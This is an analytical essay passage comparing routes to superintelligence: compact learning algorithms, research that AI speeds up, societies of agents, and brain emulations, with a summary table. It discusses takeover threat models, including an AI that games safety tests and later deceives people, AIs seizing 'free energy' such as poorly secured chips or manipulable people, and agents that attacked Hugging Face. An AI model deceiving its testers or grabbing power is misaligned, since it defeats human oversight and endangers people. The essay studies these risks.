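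Byrnes thinks recalcitrance is very high now, because nobody has the right learning algorithm, and will be low once somebody finds it. Once the new kind of AI is clearly relevant, for example because people use it for intellectual work that language models can't do, he guesses that researchers would need between zero and thirty more person-years to reach superintelligence. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, which puts the gap at millions of person-years.

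He expects the new approach to go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years of calendar time. The gap could be zero, because a single training run might produce an AI that becomes both relevant and superintelligent in the same week.

Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card could run such an AI at human speed, and even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022, or about 2 × 10^22 operations if the comparison is with GPT-4. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second would take nearly eight months, and ten would take about three weeks. This roughly matches his description of a researcher who might wait many months with a single card but would more likely use ten or so data-centre chips.

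If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew how, and governments would gain little by monitoring every large data centre. There would also be a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power would already exist to run a new kind of AI immediately in many copies or at high speed. Byrnes expects that by then there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs, each as capable and as fast as a person.

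He has other reasons besides the simple core of intelligence. He thinks anything that could stop such an AI from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from using language and doing useful work. Once it worked, its developers could easily improve it in many ways, such as adding neurons, speeding it up, making it more interested in ideas than in gossip, and merging what separate copies had learned. If they got stuck, they might find the missing tricks in around 100,000 neuroscience papers.

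Byrnes considers a Christiano-style objection that developers could use these improvements earlier, to make up for an inferior algorithm, and would then have few left by the time the AI reached human level. He replies that takeoff would be slow only if some obstacle kept an AI that could already do impressive work from reaching superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. This is a weak argument, because people often fail to foresee what will hold up a technology.

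The figure of thirty person-years also depends heavily on where Byrnes starts counting. He starts when the AI can already use language and outdo language models at something important, so its developers have already done most of the hard work. Commenters on his essay pointed out that incomplete versions would come before the complete one. One hoped that people would take the danger seriously after watching a system learn badly before it learned well. Byrnes expects most people to ignore the early versions, because language models will still be better at nearly everything. He compares these versions to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that has a few commercial uses and enthusiastic supporters but gets little attention from anyone else. His prediction about how people will react seems plausible to me, but it means that the warning signs would be public.

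Byrnes's hardware figures are easier to challenge. One commenter noted that 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take up 100 terabytes, more than the memory of 3,000 gaming cards. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that training a human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. It argues that a much more efficient method probably doesn't exist, because evolution found similar solutions in several separate lineages and engineers have since rediscovered them.

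The same essay treats retraining as a limit on self-improvement. If a human-level AI took 10^24 operations to train, and each better version took ten times as many as the last, a million chips doing 10^15 operations per second would train the first improved version in about three hours, the next in a little over a day, and the one after that in nearly twelve days. Companies have bought millions more chips since the essay appeared, so these times would now be shorter, but each version would still take ten times as long to train as the one before unless better algorithms kept reducing the computation needed.

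A seed that needs a social upbringing might not take much longer to train, but it would be harder to hide. A child who has two hours of conversation a day has had about 13,000 hours by age eighteen. A thousand copies of the seed could get through that in thirteen hours if their developers could merge what they learned. But a thousand people would have to talk to them, and some would notice that these weren't ordinary chatbots. The developers could let the copies talk to one another instead, although the Overcooked agents that trained with one another did badly with people. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone deploys the new AI, but developers who wanted it to be good with people would have a reason to deploy it earlier.

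The worst danger on this route, which Byrnes foresees, is an AI with social skills but no social motives. Each improvement to the learning algorithm would make the AI better at reading people without giving it a drive to care about them. He thinks designing that drive needs slow conceptual work, while the last steps to superintelligence need only a little more trial and error.

Testing wouldn't easily reveal this indifference, because an AI that understood its testers could behave as they hoped, while a socially clumsy one would show its indifference. An AI that keeps learning might also work out how to deceive people after it had passed the tests. One commenter suggested that a brain-like AI could be kind for the same reason that some humans are, but its developers would first have to find out what that reason is.

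### Learning from human culture

Language models already do useful intellectual work, but improving them has taken far more than thirty person-years. They need data, computing power and researchers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each operation. Together these multiply effective computation by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. It leaves open how much this improves ability. If each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much computation, a tenfold increase brings only one such gain a year.

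Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, but the cost of what those models can do falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given task to fall at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A leading company would therefore have to keep improving to keep its advantage, and a dangerous ability would reach far more people within a few years of first appearing.

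Research labour is the input that AI itself might supply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites company figures that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of its coding agent, and that each person produces eight times as much code as before. OpenAI's researchers are also using more AI. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

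Lines of code and spending are poor measures of scientific progress, because an engineer can merge eight times as many lines without making eight times as many discoveries. Anthropic's staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. These are self-reported estimates, and nobody has checked them in a controlled experiment with recent models.

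METR has also compared agents with people on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each 1% gain had taken a person about sixteen hours, worth around $2,500, and that most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The agents made only small contributions, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4% at the estimated rate.

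Their starting point may have been part of the problem. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that helps optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches looks very productive in a fresh orchard and nearly useless in one that people have already picked.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if

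(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each one-point rise has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

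The product is therefore about 0.6, so the loop amplifies progress but doesn't run away. One unit of progress from outside eventually leads to another 0.6 of a unit, then 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. At 0.9, the total would be ten. Progress could thus become very fast before the loop reached the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the loop is getting stronger.

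I wouldn't put much weight on the estimate that the loop is below the threshold now. In one of the reviewed estimates, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If we use that figure and change nothing else, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimated 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than assumed in the model, which would raise the threshold.

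Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and no further improvement to that process alone could more than double training's original efficiency. Experiments are a likely bottleneck, because they used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, by an outside estimate. A METR note (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, describes the evidence for any particular bottleneck as not overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

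AI could become superhuman at algorithms while its social intelligence improves slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. A program can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, but it may take years to find out whether advice improved a marriage. Persuading strangers is a worrying exception, because an AI can quickly see whether it worked.

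### Societies of agents

If Evans and colleagues are right, even a very fast improvement in AI wouldn't produce one dominant mind. They expect the next jump in intelligence to resemble the growth of a city, with eight billion people working alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents. One person might direct many agents, and one agent might serve many people. An agent with a difficult problem could make copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results, and each copy could divide its own part in the same way. They warn that policies aimed at a single runaway mind may address a technology that never exists.

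Evans and colleagues also think that nobody can make such a society safe one agent at a time, because people can't correct billions of agents as a parent corrects a child. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jurors have well-defined roles, whoever fills them, and agents could have such roles too. For instance, a labour ministry's AI could check a company's hiring program for discrimination, and the courts' AI could check whether the government's systems respected the constitution.

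*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Leibo and colleagues, also expects a lot from groups, but it treats large collectives as only one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that is more capable than large human organisations. The other three routes are making AI bigger, finding a new kind of AI, and having AI improve itself, and a developer could follow all four at once. In this account, a society of agents might help cause an intelligence explosion, whereas Evans and colleagues present it more as a replacement for one.

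Takeoff through a society of agents need not be slow. A human society takes about twenty years to raise a new adult, but a company with enough chips can start another copy of an agent in seconds. Genewein and colleagues calculate that ten more years of current trends would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AIs than there are people on Earth. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves within a week, using habits of cooperation that people had taken centuries to develop.

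A large population of agents might still belong to very few owners. If a million agents run on one company's model and chips, that company can change or stop them all. Checks and balances are also weaker among copies of the same model. If three auditors each miss one fraud in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fraud in a thousand, but three copies of the same model may all miss the same one in ten. Evans and colleagues want auditing systems with distinct values, which would help only if those systems also had different weaknesses.

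Institutions also depend on the motives of the people in them. Most judges care about their reputation, many care about justice, and any of them can be imprisoned for breaking the law. An agent that understood its role perfectly but had no such motives would keep to it only while doing so served its other goals. I think institutional alignment is a good idea for agents that are already fairly trustworthy, but it is risky to rely on it instead of making agents trustworthy.

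Byrnes doubts that a balance among many AIs would last. He uses the term "free energy" for untaken opportunities to gain power, such as poorly secured chips or easily manipulated people. Moderately capable AIs might use up the opportunities they could see, but a much more capable one would see others. He argues that spreading the transition over three or five stages wouldn't help, because at least one stage would still be big enough for the newest AI to overwhelm the rest. A commenter replied that years of mediocre AI hackers and swindlers would leave the world messier but better defended. They disagree about the size of the steps, as in the table of invented numbers, where a rival six months behind is either nearly level or too far behind to compete.

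### Emulations

Developers who copied an adult's brain wouldn't have to design social drives or give the copy a long upbringing. Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, a post from the 2008 debate, describes how this technology might spread if no other advanced AI existed. Carl Shulman answered him in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*.

Hanson doesn't expect anyone to spend a trillion dollars on a 1% chance of success. He expects dozens of groups to try once an attempt costs less than a billion. With so many groups using similar methods, the winner would probably be no more than about a year ahead. The winner's first emulation would be expensive to run, so its engineers would look for short cuts that didn't drive the copied person mad. They would quickly find large savings, then smaller and smaller ones. Once an emulation cost less than a skilled worker's wage, some company would start selling its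 labour, and the secrets would leak. The leader might make trillions, and its country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but others would catch up. The world economy would then settle into a much faster rate of growth.

He supports this with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its tools to build better ones, the sort of loop that is supposed to lead to a takeoff. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and other people developed its ideas. Unlike an emulation, though, Engelbart's tools couldn't do his engineers' jobs.

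Shulman's argument depends on that difference. Let s be the number of researcher-years spent on improving emulations so far, h the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h × e

Better knowledge raises e, which provides more researchers, who add to s faster. For any given amount of hardware, growth would be steady only if e depended on s in one particular way. If that relationship stayed the same, progress would become very slow with less hardware and accelerate explosively with ten times more.

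Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first doubling of efficiency takes 10,000 researcher-years. A thousand human researchers would need ten years, and a million emulated ones would need less than four days. If every later doubling takes the same amount of work, each takes half as long as the one before, because there are twice as many researchers. If each doubling takes ten times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 days, the third three months, and the fourth fifteen months. Hanson expects something like this second pattern. Shulman could reply that three doublings in four months would already put a rival who was a year behind in serious trouble.

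All this requires a hardware overhang, which might not exist. At the least detailed of the three levels that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured, one emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, so ten million chips that each do 10^15 could run only ten thousand emulations. At the next level, they could run only one. But if scanning and understanding the brain remain harder than building computers, hardware will have decades to improve before the first emulation is ready, so the later emulation arrives, the more suddenly its effects could appear.

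Hanson said Shulman was confused about basic economics. Making money from emulations doesn't make a company better at reducing their cost, he argued, because anyone else with money can also invest in research. If the company puts its emulated engineers to work on its own projects, it gives up what it could have earned by renting them out. Shulman answered that rivals can't rent emulated engineers if the leader refuses to offer them. For a while, only the leader could fund research at the new low cost, and selling the technology would risk revealing how it works. Hanson is right about the forgone rent, but I find Shulman more convincing, since a company that expected another large cost reduction within weeks would have good reason to wait before selling.

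They also disagreed about whether the copies would cooperate. Shulman imagined a government scanning a few skilled and loyal people, testing copies of them to destruction, and running millions of the most reliable. It could regularly restore them from saved versions so their values didn't drift. That would give it a workforce, a police force and an army with shared aims, which it could use to disarm every other country. Hanson doubted copies would stay so united, since twins quarrel and political movements split. He thought Shulman's fears sounded paranoid, and he expected companies to scan sane, highly paid people rather than fanatics.

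Restoring saved versions would help keep the copies loyal, but it would erase whatever they had learned since, including about one another, and a copy that forgets every month can't become a trusted colleague. A government would have to choose between workers who stay the same and workers who grow but could turn against it. Selection could also change human motives without anyone editing a brain. If early scanning is fatal, the first volunteers will be people who accept extreme risks. The copies that agree to be experimented on will be those least disturbed by producing damaged versions of themselves.

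Yudkowsky thought it unrealistic that emulations who were faster, cleverer and far more numerous than their owners, and who had all the usual human drives, would let themselves be bought and sold for even a week. He also objected that engineers who could make emulations thousands of times more efficient without driving them mad would understand them well enough to make them smarter. Shulman added that emulated researchers could study working brains in detail and use what they learned to build an AI from scratch. A million of them running at a thousand times human speed would do more than 80 million years of work in a month.

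The emulation route might therefore turn into the compact-seed route soon after it began. Emulations would start with human social motives, but researchers looking for efficiency would have good reason to keep the brain's learning algorithm and drop whatever seemed unnecessary. That might well include the tendency to get lonely, homesick or sorry for people.

### The routes compared

These entries assume that each route can work. Each speed covers the period from the first clearly relevant system to one far beyond human ability, unless the table gives another starting point.

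| Route | Bottleneck | Who could do it | Likely warning | Speed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact seed | Finding the learning algorithm, and separately the social drives | Tens of thousands of groups if Byrnes is right about hardware, large companies if he isn't | Weak early versions that few people take seriously | Up to two years on Byrnes's guess, longer if each improvement needs much more computation | An AI that understands people well and doesn't care about them |
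| Learning from human culture | Chips, data and experiments, with human researchers mattering less over time | A few companies at first, many more people as costs fall | Public models, and developers' figures on AI-assisted research | Years, with possible bursts, and much faster if the research loop passes its threshold | Developers rely on AI research that they can no longer check |
| Societies of agents | Reliable cooperation and independent oversight | Whoever controls the models and chips, along with their users | Incidents among agents already in use | Days for agents to organise, years for people to build institutions around them | Shared faults, concentrated ownership and rules that agents have no motive to keep |
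| Emulation | Scanning brains and learning how synapses behave | A government or large company first, others if the method leaks | Emulations of small animals, probably years ahead | Decades to the first human copy on most estimates, then weeks to years | One owner's army of loyal copies, cruelty to the copies, or a later AI without their human motives |
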